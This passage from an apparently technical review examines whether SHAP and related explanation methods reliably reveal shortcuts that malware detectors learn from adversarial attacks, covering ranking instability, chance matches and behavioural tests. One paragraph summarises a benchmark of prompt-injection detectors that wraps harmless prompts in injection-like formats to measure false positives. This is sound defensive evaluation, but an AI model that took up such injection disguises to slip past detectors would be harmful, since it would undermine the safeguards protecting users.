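The seed matters only if training involves random choices. When Caraker and colleagues turned off the random sampling of rows and columns, all 50 models gave the same ranking. Training on different subsets of the data still made 45 pairs unstable. Identical rankings from several seeds may therefore mean only that training involved no random choices.

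*First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* (2026), from the same researchers, describes a likely mechanism. If the first tree uses the section count where file size would have done almost as well, the errors left for the next tree slightly favour using the section count again. Over many trees, this small initial advantage can become a large gap in credit between the two features. A single model with about 15,000 trees gave the least reproducible rankings of all the methods tested, so making a detector larger does not fix the problem.

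Averaging SHAP values over independently trained models works better. On the tumour data, it raised a score for agreement between repeated runs from 0.376 to 0.925. But close pairs can need many models. For the pair with a correlation of 0.98, averages gave different orders 45% of the time with ten models and 30% of the time with 25. Caraker and colleagues report no disagreement for averages over 50 models, but they had only 50 models, so unless they reused some, they had only one such average and nothing to compare it with.

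An averaged ranking also doesn't describe any particular detector. It suits a claim about what detectors tend to learn from GAMMA, but a company that wants to know what its own detector relies on needs that detector's ranking. Caraker and colleagues prove that if two equally good models rank two features in opposite orders, no single ranking can put those features in order and agree with both models.

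Whether retraining seems to matter also depends on how one measures agreement. *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification* (2026) compared SHAP rankings of 47 features across 190 pairs of seeds. The average overlap between top-five lists (the number of features in both lists divided by the number in either) was 0.80 for boosted trees but only 0.38 for a neural network. The boosted-tree result is fairly reassuring for malware detectors that use boosted trees.

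Full rankings from different types of model had correlations of 0.83 to 0.98, but their top-five lists had an average overlap score of 0.44, or about three shared features out of five. The correlations were high because most features hardly mattered in any of the models. With 2,381 features, a high correlation between two full rankings would be even weaker evidence that their top 20 features matched.

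### Running SHAP again, or using another method

For models other than trees, SHAP values are usually estimates based on random sampling. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) repeatedly ran KernelSHAP, a common version of SHAP, on the same model and input. For one rejected loan application, two runs gave top-three lists that shared no features. Across four datasets, retraining the model generally changed the explanations more on the smaller datasets, and rerunning SHAP changed them more on the larger ones.

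Caraker and colleagues found that rerunning KernelSHAP on a single neural network made 11% of feature pairs unstable, while retraining the network made 87% unstable. That fits the pattern, because the tumour dataset is small. They also ranked features by averages over many inputs, which reduces some of the noise in each explanation. Boosted-tree detectors largely avoid this noise, because SHAP values can be computed exactly for trees.

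Switching to another explanation method can change more of a ranking. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists, 21 of whom had often seen explanation methods disagree about the same prediction. They also compared six methods, including KernelSHAP and LIME. For a model that sorts news articles by topic, most pairs of methods put the same word at fewer than 10% of the top 11 ranks. For images divided into regions, LIME and KernelSHAP agreed on 95% of the top regions. The researchers suggest that disagreement may grow with the number of features, which would be a problem for malware detectors because they often use many.

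In 86% of responses to a follow-up survey, people either settled such disagreements by an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know how to settle them. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that the methods agree. This doesn't help with an existing detector, and agreement doesn't prove accuracy, because the way a model treats unrealistic files can mislead both LIME and KernelSHAP. Two methods may also disagree because they measure different things, so disagreement doesn't prove that either is wrong.

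Warnecke, Arp and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Deep Learning in Security*, made an early comparison of six methods on neural networks that detect Android malware, malicious PDF files and vulnerable source code. They judged the methods by six criteria:

- accuracy: whether removing the top features lowers the score
- sparsity: whether only a few features get most of the credit
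- completeness: whether the method gives a usable explanation for every input
- stability: whether another run gives the same result
- efficiency: how long an explanation takes
- robustness: whether an attacker can manipulate the explanation

SHAP did badly in Warnecke and colleagues' comparison. Two runs shared between 0.7% and 44% of their top features, depending on the detector, and removing SHAP's top features lowered the scores less, on average, than removing those picked by any other method. Warnecke and colleagues recommended two methods that use the network's internal weights and give the same result every time.

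Their stability result doesn't carry over to boosted-tree detectors, because they used KernelSHAP. Later work has also shown that their criterion is incomplete, because it compares repeated runs on one network and not explanations of retrained networks. There is a hint of this in their own study. When they trained new networks to imitate two of the detectors and explained them with one of the recommended methods, the top ten features overlapped with the original's by only about 70% for one detector and 55% for the other.

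Another of their findings has held up better. In all four systems, some influential features seemed to have nothing to do with security, such as the number of US letter-sized boxes in a PDF file. Explanations can evidently help researchers notice suspicious features. But these researchers judged whether features were relevant after seeing which ones ranked highly, which makes it easy to find a story that fits the ranking.

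### Choosing among 26,191 averages

Eleven attack settings and 2,381 features give 26,191 averages. Testing whether each one is unusually high for its attack, with a 5% false-positive rate, would flag about 1,310 of them even if the detector treated all the attacks alike. Looking through the rankings for features that make sense is a less formal version of the same search.

Some matches are to be expected by luck. Suppose an attack alters 100 of the 2,381 features, and a top-20 list consists of features picked at random. The chance that the first pick is not an altered feature is 2,281/2,381. The chance for the second is then 2,280/2,380, and so on for 20 picks. The chance of at least one match is therefore

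$$1 - \frac{2281}{2381}\cdot\frac{2280}{2380}\cdots\frac{2262}{2362} \approx 0.58$$

The same method gives the number of matches that would be surprising:

| Features the attack alters | Average number of matches by luck | Chance of at least one match | Matches needed for a chance below 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.08 | 8% | 2 |
| 100 | 0.84 | 58% | 3 |
| 512 | 4.3 | 99% | 8 |

The last row is realistic for attacks that add a lot of content, because the added content can change most of the 512 features in the byte histogram and the byte-entropy histogram.

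Chance matches are usually more common in real rankings than in random ones. This is because many EMBER features, such as slots for rarely imported functions, will get almost no credit in any detector. If only 500 features get noticeable credit, and they include all 100 altered ones, the chance of at least one match rises from 58% to 99%.

Some of the matches that Kozak and colleagues report are more likely to occur by chance than others. For GAMMA they name one feature, the total number of sections, which has less than a 1% chance of appearing in a random top-20 list. For FGSM they point to features in the byte histogram. Since the histogram has 256 features, a random top-20 list would include at least one of them about 90% of the time.

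Their two versions of AMG show how flexible such matching can be. The text-string count stood out for the trained version and the section count for the random one, and the researchers linked each to a change that AMG can make. The trained version may well tend to add text. But AMG can also add sections, so the reverse result would have been just as easy to explain. When an attack can alter almost every feature group, almost any ranking would seem to match it.

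### Shared features and hashed features

Leaving out features that matter for every attack, as Kozak and colleagues did, makes the ranking depend more on chance, because the remaining features have lower average importance and near-ties are more common among them. Chance also affects which features seem to be shared. Suppose a feature matters equally in all eleven settings and has a 90% chance of making each top-20 list. If the lists vary independently, it appears in all eleven only 31% of the time. When it misses a list, it can seem specific to the attacks whose lists it made.

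A feature just below the cutoff is even more misleading. If it has a 10% chance of making each of the eleven lists, it has a 38% chance of making exactly one. It then looks distinctive of that attack, although it matters just as much for the other ten. Publishing the averages for all the settings side by side, with intervals, would expose such cases.

Hashed features are hard to interpret even if their rank is certain. If the files in a collection import 50,000 different functions, each of EMBER's 1,024 function slots holds about 49 of them on average. One of these slots is "import_1252", which gained importance in the Bari experiment. The import features start at position 944, which makes it the 309th. Only 256 of them are library slots, so it must be a function slot whether EMBER lists libraries or functions first. GAMMA samples and ordinary malware may have filled it with different functions,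 but we can't tell from its high rank whether they did.

To find out which functions fall into the slot, a researcher has to go back to the files and list them separately for altered malware, unmodified malware and goodware. If the slot holds one function commonly used by malware and 48 harmless ones, the detector may raise the score of a harmless program that imports any of them.

### Predictions fixed in advance

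To prevent this, the researcher can write down, before computing any SHAP values, which features each attack should affect. One way is to apply the attack to programs outside the SHAP analysis and list the features that change consistently. If the attack adds known function names, the hash function gives the exact feature slots. The plan should also fix the length of the list of top-ranked features, the version of SHAP and the background data, because adjusting them later would again let the researcher search for a match.

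If the detector recognises an attack by its trace, the listed features should rank highly, and their SHAP values should push the prediction towards "harmful". The researcher counts how many of them reach the top 20 and compares that count with the number expected by chance, as in the table above.

A stricter comparison also matches each list of predictions with the rankings for the other attacks. With five attacks, the lists and rankings can be paired in 120 ways. If the pairings were arbitrary, the correct one would have the largest total overlap one time in 120. Features that rank highly for every attack add equally to all the pairings, so they can stay in. The comparison also accounts for detectors using some features far more than others.

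The test can also include an attack that leaves almost no trace, such as Partial DOS. The researcher would predict that its ranking matches the one for the same programs before alteration, within the bootstrap intervals. If a header feature that the attack never touches rose to the top, the prediction would have failed, and the researcher would have to look for an error in the analysis before trusting the matches for the other attacks.

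## Do explanations find shortcuts that researchers planted?

Nobody knows for certain what EXE-scanner learned, so its SHAP rankings can't be checked against a known answer. Researchers can create a known answer by planting a shortcut in the training data and confirming that the model uses it. They can then check whether an explanation method identifies the shortcut. This is easiest with images, because a mark is simple to add and anyone can see whether an explanation highlights it.

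### Confirming that a model uses the mark

In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained models to sort X-rays of hands by stage of growth, X-rays of knees by severity of arthritis and photographs of dogs by breed. They marked the training images of one class only, using a small tag with a hospital's initials, a pattern of stripes or a blur over the background.

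A model trained on such images could use the mark or ignore it. To find out, the researchers took unmarked images that the model did not assign to the marked class, added the mark, and counted how many the model now assigned to that class:

$$\text{score} = P\bigl[f(x_{\text{marked}}) = j \mid f(x) \neq j\bigr]$$

Here $f(x)$ is the class the model predicts, and $j$ is the class that carried the mark in training. The researchers counted a model as reliant on a mark if its score was above 0.85, and as clean if its score was below 0.1 for every class and all three marks.

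This score is a behavioural test of claim 2, that the output depends on the trace, and it needs no explanation method. It doesn't show that a model that relies on the tag ignores everything else in the image. The model might also recognise a child's hand from the bones.

The researchers tested three types of explanation. The first type, four attribution methods based on gradients, measures how much the output changes when a pixel changes slightly. The second measures how strongly a class score responds to a concept, such as "hospital tag", which the analyst defines with examples. The third ranks the training images by their influence on a prediction. The researchers did not test SHAP or use tables of named features, so the results apply to malware detectors only by analogy.

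### When the analyst knows what to look for

An analyst who already suspects the tag would naturally start by explaining predictions on images that contain it. Adebayo and colleagues compared the resulting attribution maps with an ideal map that highlights only the tag. They made the same comparison for clean models given tagged images, where the maps should not highlight the tag. Their similarity measure is close to 0 for unrelated images and 1 for identical ones, and they treat values above 0.75 as high. The table shows the range of similarity scores across the four attribution methods.

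| Task | Reliant models | Clean models |
|---|---|---|
| Hand X-rays | 0.65–0.81 | 0.46–0.61 |
| Knee X-rays | 0.47–0.76 | 0.41–0.63 |
| Dog breeds | 0.71–0.88 | 0.73–0.81 |

The methods highlighted the tag both in models that relied on it and in clean models. For dog breeds, the simplest gradient method gave 0.71 for reliant models and 0.76 for clean ones. An analyst who saw the tag highlighted in one of these maps could not have told whether the model used it.

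Some of these false alarms may be partly correct. The score counts only changed predictions, so a clean model could respond slightly to the tag without changing its prediction. A map dominated by the tag would still greatly overstate the effect of a tag that changes fewer than one prediction in ten.

The blur was much harder to find. On blurred images, maps from models that relied on the blur scored only 0.13–0.35 for similarity to the ideal map. This result is less certain than the one for the tag, because another table in the appendix seems to give 0.49–0.92 for the same comparison on hand X-rays. The concept method also detected the tag and the stripes but struggled with the blur, and it was less prone to false alarms than the attribution methods.

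A malware analyst who knows the attack is in this easier position. The analyst can generate altered files, knows which parts the attack changes, and can compute SHAP values for the "harmful" score on those files. For images, Adebayo and colleagues similarly recommend explaining inputs that contain the suspected signal, and explaining the output for the class that the signal accompanied in training.

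How well this works probably depends on how the attack's trace is spread over the features. A jump in the section count is concentrated in one feature, like the tag. An attack that slightly shifts hundreds of byte frequencies is more like the blur, since each feature's SHAP value may be too small to stand out.

A clean model given tagged images is like a detector that never trained on an attack but receives files altered by it. The Bari researchers' detector was in this position, and its top features still changed with the attack. For a known attack, wrongly concluding that a detector has learned to recognise it is therefore at least as much of a worry as missing a real shortcut.

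### When nobody has named the shortcut

An analyst who doesn't suspect the tag may look only at explanations for ordinary images. To imitate this, Adebayo and colleagues compared the maps that reliant and clean models produced for images without the mark. If the maps are very similar, nothing in them would alert the analyst. For hand X-rays and the tag, the similarity was 0.35 to 0.39 with three of the methods and 0.75 with the fourth.

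The researchers concluded that the methods do not reveal an unknown signal. That conclusion fits the 0.75 but fits the other three figures less well, since they count as weak similarity on the researchers' own scale. The maps evidently differed, but two clean models trained from different random starting points might differ just as much, and the published tables don't include that comparison. An analyst also often has just one model and no clean copy to compare it with.

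The researchers then tested the explanations with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed model for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The researchers warned only half of the groups about possible spurious signals. The table gives the median ratings.

| Explanation shown | Clean model, no warning | Reliant model, no warning | Clean model, warning | Reliant model, warning |
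|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution map (SmoothGrad) | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

The only group that rejected the reliant model was the one that had both a warning and concept scores. The attribution maps may have had some effect, since people who saw them rated the reliant model a point lower than the clean one. But people who had a warning and no explanation rated the reliant model a point higher than the clean one, so a one-point difference is weak evidence.

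### Differences that people cannot see

Later the same year, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) reached a more optimistic conclusion in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*. They asked whether explanations contain any information about a planted shortcut, even if people can't see it. They replaced the human analyst with a classifier that receives an explanation and predicts whether it came from a model that relies on the shortcut or from a clean one. Their score is the classifier's accuracy on models it has not seen before, so 50% means the explanations contained nothing the classifier could use.

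For each shortcut, the researchers trained 100 models that relied on it and 100 clean models, all on simple pictures of shapes. The shortcut was a small square, a stripe or noise over the whole image. The researchers trained the classifier on 70 models of each kind and tested it on the other 30.

With attribution maps, its accuracy was 72% to 83% on one set of pictures and 99% to 100% on the other. On the second set, it was at least 98% even for pictures that lacked the mark and belonged to other classes. The researchers could see nothing in those maps that a person might use to identify the models that relied on the mark.

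Adebayo and colleagues measured how similar the maps were on average, while Cardozo and colleagues tested whether any consistent difference separated them. Maps can be very similar and still be easy to separate. In the invented table of four SHAP averages, the section count had a value of 0.05 for unaltered malware in the detector trained without the attack and 0.06 in the one trained with it. If these values barely changed with retraining, a classifier could tell the two kinds of detector apart perfectly, but no analyst would see a problem in a value of 0.06.

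The similarity measure may also distinguish poorly between good and bad explanations. When Cardozo and colleagues applied it to artificial explanations, a perfect explanation scored 1.000 against the ideal map and pure noise scored 0.965. Their own classifier was 82% accurate with the perfect explanations and 51% accurate with the noise.

Unlike a human analyst, the classifier also learned from explanations of 140 models labelled by whether they relied on the shortcut. The shortcut was unknown only in the sense that the mark could be missing from the picture being examined, because someone had to know about the shortcut to train the models that relied on it. A security team could do the same for GAMMA by training many detectors with and without it, but would then know the attack well enough to test its own detector directly. For an attack that nobody has seen, there would be no examples to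 learn from.

### Sorting explanations into groups

Another method, Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), computes an attribution map for every image and automatically groups similar maps. If a model uses a watermark in some images and the person's mouth in others, the two kinds of map may form separate groups. An analyst can then inspect a few examples from each group without knowing the shortcut in advance.

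Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, tested SpRAy on nine image datasets with known shortcuts. Eight of them had only 1,000 images for training and validation, and the shortcut matched the class in up to 98% of the images. SpRAy produced usable groups for five of the nine datasets. It failed on both datasets in which models had to recognise blond hair and could use the person's gender as a shortcut. Like the blur and unlike the tag, gender shows in many parts of an image at once.

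SpRAy also failed on a dataset that resembles the malware case. The task was to recognise cancer in tissue images from two hospitals whose images differ in colour. One hospital supplied 98% of the healthy tissue and the other supplied 98% of the cancerous tissue, much as EXE-scanner's goodware and malware came from different collections. The model was right on 99% of the validation images, which had the same imbalance, but on only 55% of test images split equally among the four combinations of hospital and diagnosis.

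Even the five successes may be hard to repeat. Some took extensive tuning, and Delzer and Bender could recognise a good grouping because they already knew the shortcut. They doubt that someone who did not know it could get the same results.

They had more success with a method that edits an image until the model's prediction changes. A judge then decides whether the edited image really belongs to the other class. If only the watermark changed, the model has a shortcut, and the edited image is added to the training data with its original label. Of the five correction methods that Delzer and Bender compared, this one had the highest accuracy averaged over the groups on six of the nine datasets. The judge in these experiments was a model trained on balanced data, which stood in for a human expert. A malware analyst would need a judge that can tell whether an edited program is still harmful.

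### Candidates first, then a check on the model

*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) looks for possible shortcuts in text classification data and then tests whether a classifier uses them, without using attributions in either step. A language model reads training examples without their labels and writes candidate patterns as yes-or-no rules, such as whether a sentence contains a negation. A statistical filter keeps the rules that predict a label in two separate parts of the data. Another language model then rewrites texts to remove a pattern while preserving the meaning, and the researchers measure how far the classifier's probability for the associated label falls.

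They applied this to BERT and RoBERTa, two language models from the late 2010s, after training them to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. Ten patterns passed the statistical filter, and the rewriting test confirmed that BERT used nine of them and RoBERTa used six.

One of the rejected patterns paired "always" or "every" in the first sentence with "never" or "no" in the second. The odds of a contradiction were ten times higher with this pattern than without it, yet removing it had no reliable effect on either model. The pattern was in the data (claim 1), but the models did not depend on it (claim 2). Three other patterns affected BERT but not RoBERTa, so models trained on the same data can use different shortcuts.

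The method can miss patterns that a classifier relies on. On film reviews, it confirmed none of the 13 patterns it could test. Ravuru and Srivastava consider this the right result, because a sentiment classifier is supposed to use words that express a feeling. But the rewritten reviews had to express the same feeling, so the language model presumably replaced one negative word with another. The classifier could have relied on the replacement, so its unchanged answer would not prove that it had ignored the original word. The same problem would arise if someone removed GAMMA's extra sections from a file but left GAMMA's other traces.

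The method can only find shortcuts that someone can write as a yes-or-no rule. This matters less for boosted-tree malware detectors, which are themselves built from rules such as "more than ten sections". When patterns occur together, the method removes them in one edit, so the measured effect may be larger than that of any single pattern.

### How evenly the credit is spread

Attributions can be informative even if nobody has a particular shortcut in mind. Melis, Scalas and colleagues (2020), in *Do Gradient-based Explanations Tell Anything About Adversarial Robustness to Android Malware?*, reasoned that a detector which relies on a few features is easier to evade than one which relies on many. They tested whether the spread of credit over the features predicts how well a detector withstands evasion. One of their two measures of evenness is

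$$E = \frac{1}{m}\cdot\frac{\sum_i |r_i|}{\max_i |r_i|}$$

where $r_i$ is the credit of feature $i$ and $m$ is the number of features considered. It equals 1 if all the features get equal credit and $1/m$ if a single feature gets all of it.

For one malicious app, a standard nonlinear detector gave its top feature 10.35% of the credit, while a detector designed to spread its weights gave no feature more than 3.51%. The second detector was generally much harder to evade, though it caught slightly less unaltered malware.

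Evenness and robustness were also correlated among apps examined by the same detector, but the strength of the correlation varied. For logistic regression, a simple linear model, the correlation was 0.71 on apps from 2010 to 2012 and 0.49 on apps from 2014 to 2016. For ridge regression, another linear model, it was only 0.10 on the newer apps.

These figures come from an attribution method that multiplies each feature's value by the gradient. In a linear model this gives $w_i x_i$, which is also the SHAP value $w_i(x_i - \mu_i)$ when the background is a file with every feature at zero. The result is therefore more directly relevant to SHAP than the image experiments are. With the gradient alone, evenness was the same for every app in linear detectors, so it was useless for them.

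Melis and colleagues checked their attributions against the detectors' behaviour, which makes their result more convincing than a match judged by eye. But the evenness of attributions doesn't show whether a detector uses a shortcut, because one that relied equally on 200 peculiarities of a single malware collection would also have very even attributions. Their result also covers only attacks that add a small number of yes-or-no features, whereas attacks on Windows programs can shift hundreds of measurements at once.

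### Faults in how the data were collected

SHAP has helped to find some shortcuts that got into security data by accident. In *Debugging Malware Classification Models Based on Event Logs with Explainable AI*, Gwak, Wakodikar and colleagues trained detectors on logs of what Windows programs did while running. The features counted events such as opening a file or reading a setting. They used a random forest, which combines many decision trees, and explained it with SHAP's algorithm for trees.

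The researchers' first dataset had logs from 700 malicious and 699 harmless programs, and the detector was right every time. SHAP showed that it relied on counts of file and registry events (the registry is where Windows stores settings). In the explanations for harmless programs, all of these counts were zero, which is implausible for programs such as Word and Chrome. The logging system had been overwriting events before it could save them. After the researchers fixed this and collected the harmless logs again, accuracy was 99.6%.

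The second dataset had 148 malicious and 148 harmless scripts, and again the detector made no mistakes. SHAP ranked four file operations at the top, with high counts in harmless scripts and low counts in malicious ones. The researchers suspected that the recording environment had caused this difference, so they reran all the scripts, with both kinds in the same environments.

| Average count per script | Harmless | Malicious |
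|---|---|---|
| Top-ranked file operation, first collection | 78.9 | 1.5 |
| The same operation, second collection | 4.4 | 6.4 |

Accuracy fell to 85%. SHAP had suggested where to look, but the new recordings showed that the difference came from the environment, not the scripts.

Although these shortcuts were unknown, the result need not contradict the image experiments, because the researchers had advantages that Adebayo and colleagues' participants lacked. There were only about 70 features, with readable names, and the fault affected nearly all the files in a class, so the researchers didn't need to pick the right examples to see it. A table of average counts for each class would probably have revealed both faults without SHAP.

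SHAP did not find every shortcut, either. The researchers noticed by hand that file paths in the malicious logs named one disk volume and those in the harmless logs named another, and they removed this feature before training. The first dataset may still contain a similar fault, because the malicious programs ran in a virtual machine and the harmless ones on ordinary computers, and Gwak and colleagues report re-collecting only the harmless logs. Some of the 99.6% could therefore come from the difference between the machines.

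EXE-scanner's malware and goodware also came from different sources, so traces of those sources could have shown up in its SHAP rankings. But Kozak and colleagues were looking for signs of the attacks, and they left the timestamp out of their published list. Someone looking for differences between the data sources might have started with the timestamp.

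## What test shows that a detector depends on an attack's trace?

Gwak and colleagues checked the tentative SHAP evidence about file operations by rerunning all the scripts in the same environments. This was a behavioural test, which changes the input or the training data and measures how the detector's output changes. Five such tests can help show whether a detector depends on an attack's trace.

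| Test | What the researcher changes | What the researcher measures | Claim it bears on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alter goodware | Harmless files get the attack's alteration | False positive rate | 2: the output depends on the trace |
| Restore features | Trace features in adversarial samples go back to their original values | Recall | 4: detection would fail without the trace |
| Leave out an attack | The training data lack one attack family | Recall on that family, and false positives on goodware altered the same way | 3: the dependence came from training on the attack |
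| Hold out a source | The training data lack one whole collection of files | Recall and false positives on that collection | 4, by checking a rival explanation |
| Balance the alteration | Goodware and malware in the training data get the same alteration | Both rates | 3 and 4 |

Claim 1, that the altered files carry a trace at all, needs no detector and so none of these tests.

### Altering harmless programs

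Suppose a detector trained on GAMMA samples flags 10 of 1,000 goodware files. A researcher adds ten sections of content from other harmless programs to each file, and the detector now flags 310. The programs behave as before, so the added sections alone raised the false positive rate from 1% to 31%. Claim 2 is true of this detector, and the effect is an increase in flagged files, as it would have to be if the detector recognised the attack.

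The result doesn't show which feature is responsible, because adding sections also changes the file size, the byte counts and the text statistics. The researcher can narrow it down by appending the same content to each file without adding a section. If the false positive rate is then only 3%, most of the rise comes from the section features.

The result also doesn't show where the dependence came from. If a second detector, trained on the same data without the attack, went from 1% to 4% on the same files, then 27 points of the first detector's 30-point rise would depend on having trained on the attack. This is the same two-by-two comparison as before, using decisions instead of SHAP values.

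The test can miss a dependence. Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and the detector adds 0.3 to the score of any file with many sections. Goodware that scored 0.1 rises to 0.4 and still passes, while malware whose score an attack had lowered to 0.3 rises to 0.6 and gets flagged. The false positive rate doesn't change even though the scores do, which is a reason to record scores as well as labels. Content copied from harmless programs may also lower the score and mask the effect of the sections that contain it.

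The test can also wrongly suggest a dependence if the altered files are broken, because a detector may reasonably flag a file whose headers contradict its contents. Researchers can reduce this risk by altering the program itself, checking that it still runs, and extracting the features again. If they instead change the section count in a row of EMBER features but not the other section measurements, the row describes a file that cannot exist.

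The false positive rate in use depends partly on how many harmless programs naturally have that many sections, so the 31% rate on altered goodware does not predict it. If one harmless program in 200 has that many, and the detector flags these programs at the same 31% rate, the rule adds about 0.15 percentage points to the overall false positive rate.

In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) ran a similar test on detectors of prompt injection, which is text that tries to override a language model's instructions. They took 333 harmless prompts on subjects such as security and altered each one in three ways that resemble how attacks arrive, by wrapping it in a data format, burying it in other text, or placing it after an official-looking prefix. The table compares false positive rates on these prompts with the rates on the full set of 1,472 harmless prompts they came from.

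| Detector | Trained on | Unaltered prompts | Altered prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa-v3, a small language model | Prompt injections | 38% | 81% |
| DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT | Prompt injections | 47% | 78% |
| Logistic regression on word frequencies | Prompt injections | 41% | 79% |
| Llama Guard 3-1B | General safety categories | 18% | 22% |

The alteration clearly affects the first three detectors. The small change for Llama Guard is weak evidence that training on injections created the dependence, because Llama Guard differs from the others in many ways and catches only 42% of ordinary injections. Shire and Kim also advise caution about the official-looking prefix, which could make a borderline prompt less clearly harmless.

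### Taking the trace out of adversarial samples

In the second test, the researcher takes adversarial samples that the detector catches and removes the trace, but keeps whatever makes the malware look harmless. For GAMMA, moving the added content from new sections to the end of the file does roughly this, because it restores the original section count and keeps the harmless content in the file. If recall falls from 95% to 40%, detection of more than half the samples depended on the sections, and claim 4 is true of those samples.

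If recall stays at 94%, the detector may still need the trace, because it may recognise the attack by another part of the trace. Suppose either a high section count or a large file size is enough to flag a file. Restoring only one of them changes nothing, but restoring both makes the detector miss the file. The researcher therefore has to restore the trace features together as well as one at a time.

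Removing features can itself also reduce a classifier's accuracy. In *An analysis of different xAI methods for explaining malware image classifications*, de Jonge (2026) studied a neural network that classifies programs from images of their bytes. Twelve of its 14 classes are malware families. Blanking the file section that SHAP ranked highest for each class cut accuracy from 99.93% to 62.92%, and blanking the top three cut it to below 50%.

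Those figures are weaker support for the SHAP rankings than they seem, because blanking three sections at random was enough to lower accuracy to about 72%. Much of the drop therefore came from giving the network pictures unlike any in its training data. The ranking still did better than chance, but the random baseline is needed to measure by how much.

What to put in place of a suspect feature depends on why it is suspect. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Bias in the Shadows*, deal with this in classifiers of encrypted network traffic, which cannot read the content of a message and have to rely on things like packet headers and timing. They first rank every packet field by how much it reveals about the label, corrected for chance. They then use knowledge of the protocols to sort the top fields into three types:

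- fields that give away the label because of how someone collected the data
- fields whose absolute values identify a particular machine or session
- low-level fields that reflect the network environment

For the second type, they replace absolute values with relative ones. For example, a packet's sequence number could become its distance from the first number in the connection, which keeps the order of the packets but drops the arbitrary starting point. If the field then reveals much less about the label, most of its value came from identifying the machine or session. For the third type, they compare the field's distribution within each class across datasets. Like claim 1, both checks concern the data. Wang and colleagues test whether a classifier uses the fields by zeroing them, randomising them or making them relative, and measuring the change in performance.

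Their ranking assesses each field separately, so it can miss a field that is uninformative alone but decisive in combination with another. Boosted trees are good at finding such combinations. Their argument that any field a model exploits must reveal something about the label therefore does not always hold. The ranking is a sensible way to choose which fields to test first, but a low rank is a poor reason to leave a field untested.

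### What adding up attributions leaves out

*Empirical Quantification of Spurious Correlations in Malware Detection*, from June 2025, measured how much malware detectors rely on irrelevant parts of a file, without changing any file. It used integrated gradients, a method that blends a blank input into the real one and adds up how strongly the output responds to each byte along the way. The researchers tested two neural networks that take raw bytes, MalConv and BBDNN, on 210 malware and 210 goodware files. They squared each byte's attribution, summed the squares over each part of the file, and divided by the total.

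| Detector | Files | DOS header | Unused space between sections | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MalConv | Goodware | 4.9% | 25.7% | 53.9% |
| MalConv | Malware | 7.1% | 9.1% | 51.1% |
| BBDNN | Goodware | 2.3% | 40.8% | 48.0% |
| BBDNN | Malware | 2.7% | 11.2% | 55.3% |

A share of 40.8% for bytes that do nothing is a good reason to be suspicious, but it doesn't measure how many files would get a different label if those bytes changed. The share uses squared attributions, which removes their direction, so two bytes with values of +0.3 and −0.3 both add to it even if their effects on the score cancel. The attributions are also relative to a blank file, which is very different from comparing two real programs.

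The study's zero scores for content after the last section also need careful interpretation. Both networks had these zeros, but MalConv read only the first megabyte of a file and BBDNN only the first 100 kilobytes. Most of the files were longer than a megabyte, and in those files, content at the end would usually have been cut off before it reached either network.

A behavioural test would be easy here, because Windows ignores the unused space. One could copy the unused bytes of malware into goodware and vice versa, then count the labels that change. If only 1% change, the 40.8% hardly matters in practice, but if 30% change, the network has a serious weakness. Repeating the swap with goodware from several software makers would also help. All the goodware in the study came from one folder of a fresh Windows 11 installation, so its unused bytes may reflect Microsoft's tools more than harmless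 programs in general.

### Leaving one attack out of training

The third test compares a detector trained on an attack with one trained without it. Their recall on the attack usually differs, but that alone doesn't show that the first detector learned the trace, because it could also have learned from the malware in the adversarial samples. The false positives on altered goodware from the first test help separate these explanations. Suppose training on the attack raises recall from 60% to 95%. If the false positive rate stays at 1%, the detector probably learned something about the malware, but if it rises to 31%, the detector learned the trace, perhaps along with other things.

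In *Adversarial Training for Raw-Binary Malware Classifiers*, Lucas, Pai and colleagues (2023) tested whether training the MalConv detector on some attacks helps it against others. They used three attacks: one rewrites code in place, one moves code and fills the gaps, and one adds bytes in a new section at the end of the file. Each training batch was half ordinary files and half altered ones. They then ran every attack anew against each retrained detector, using 100 malware files and repeating the attacks five times.

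Before this training, moving code succeeded in 90% of attempts, adding bytes at the end in 84%, and rewriting code in 26%. Training on moved code cut these rates to 14%, 65% and 15%, averaged over several versions of the training. Training on rewritten code transferred much less well, and at best it cut moving code's success rate to 76%.

Lucas and colleagues also trained one detector on all three attacks and tested it on a different set of alterations, which included renaming sections, adding sections and breaking the file's checksum. It caught 49% of the altered malware, compared with 23% for the original detector. But the alterations weren't entirely new to it, because one of the training attacks also adds a section to hold its bytes. When two attack families change the same part of a file, leaving one of them out doesn't remove its trace from the training data.

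Another of their comparisons more directly addresses what the detector learned. They trained on random versions of the attacks, which make the same kinds of change without choosing bytes to fool the detector.

| Attack | Success before training | After training on random changes | After training on optimised changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moved code | 90% | 78% | 13% |
| Bytes added at the end | 84% | 79% | 30% |

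If the detector had learned only that moved code or extra bytes are a bad sign, it should have learned nearly as much from the random versions, which have the same structural marks. So it probably learned something about the optimised bytes. Another explanation is that random changes seldom fool a detector, which leaves few errors for further training to correct. The detector may then not learn to use a trace in the data because it already classifies those files correctly.

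### When training on altered malware helps with unaltered malware

Adversarial samples might make a detector better at recognising the underlying malware without teaching it anything about the attack's trace. *Phantomware* (Rullo, 2026) bears on this possibility because it studies new malware families for which only a few examples exist. For each of 57 families, Rullo trained MalConv on five files from that family and the files from all the others, then tested it on the family's ten most recent files. MalConv missed 10.5% of the test files overall.

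To compare with his own method, Rullo altered the five known files with a range of attacks and retrained the network's last layer on the samples that evaded it. The most striking results are for the Vflooder family. The original detector had caught one in ten of its files.

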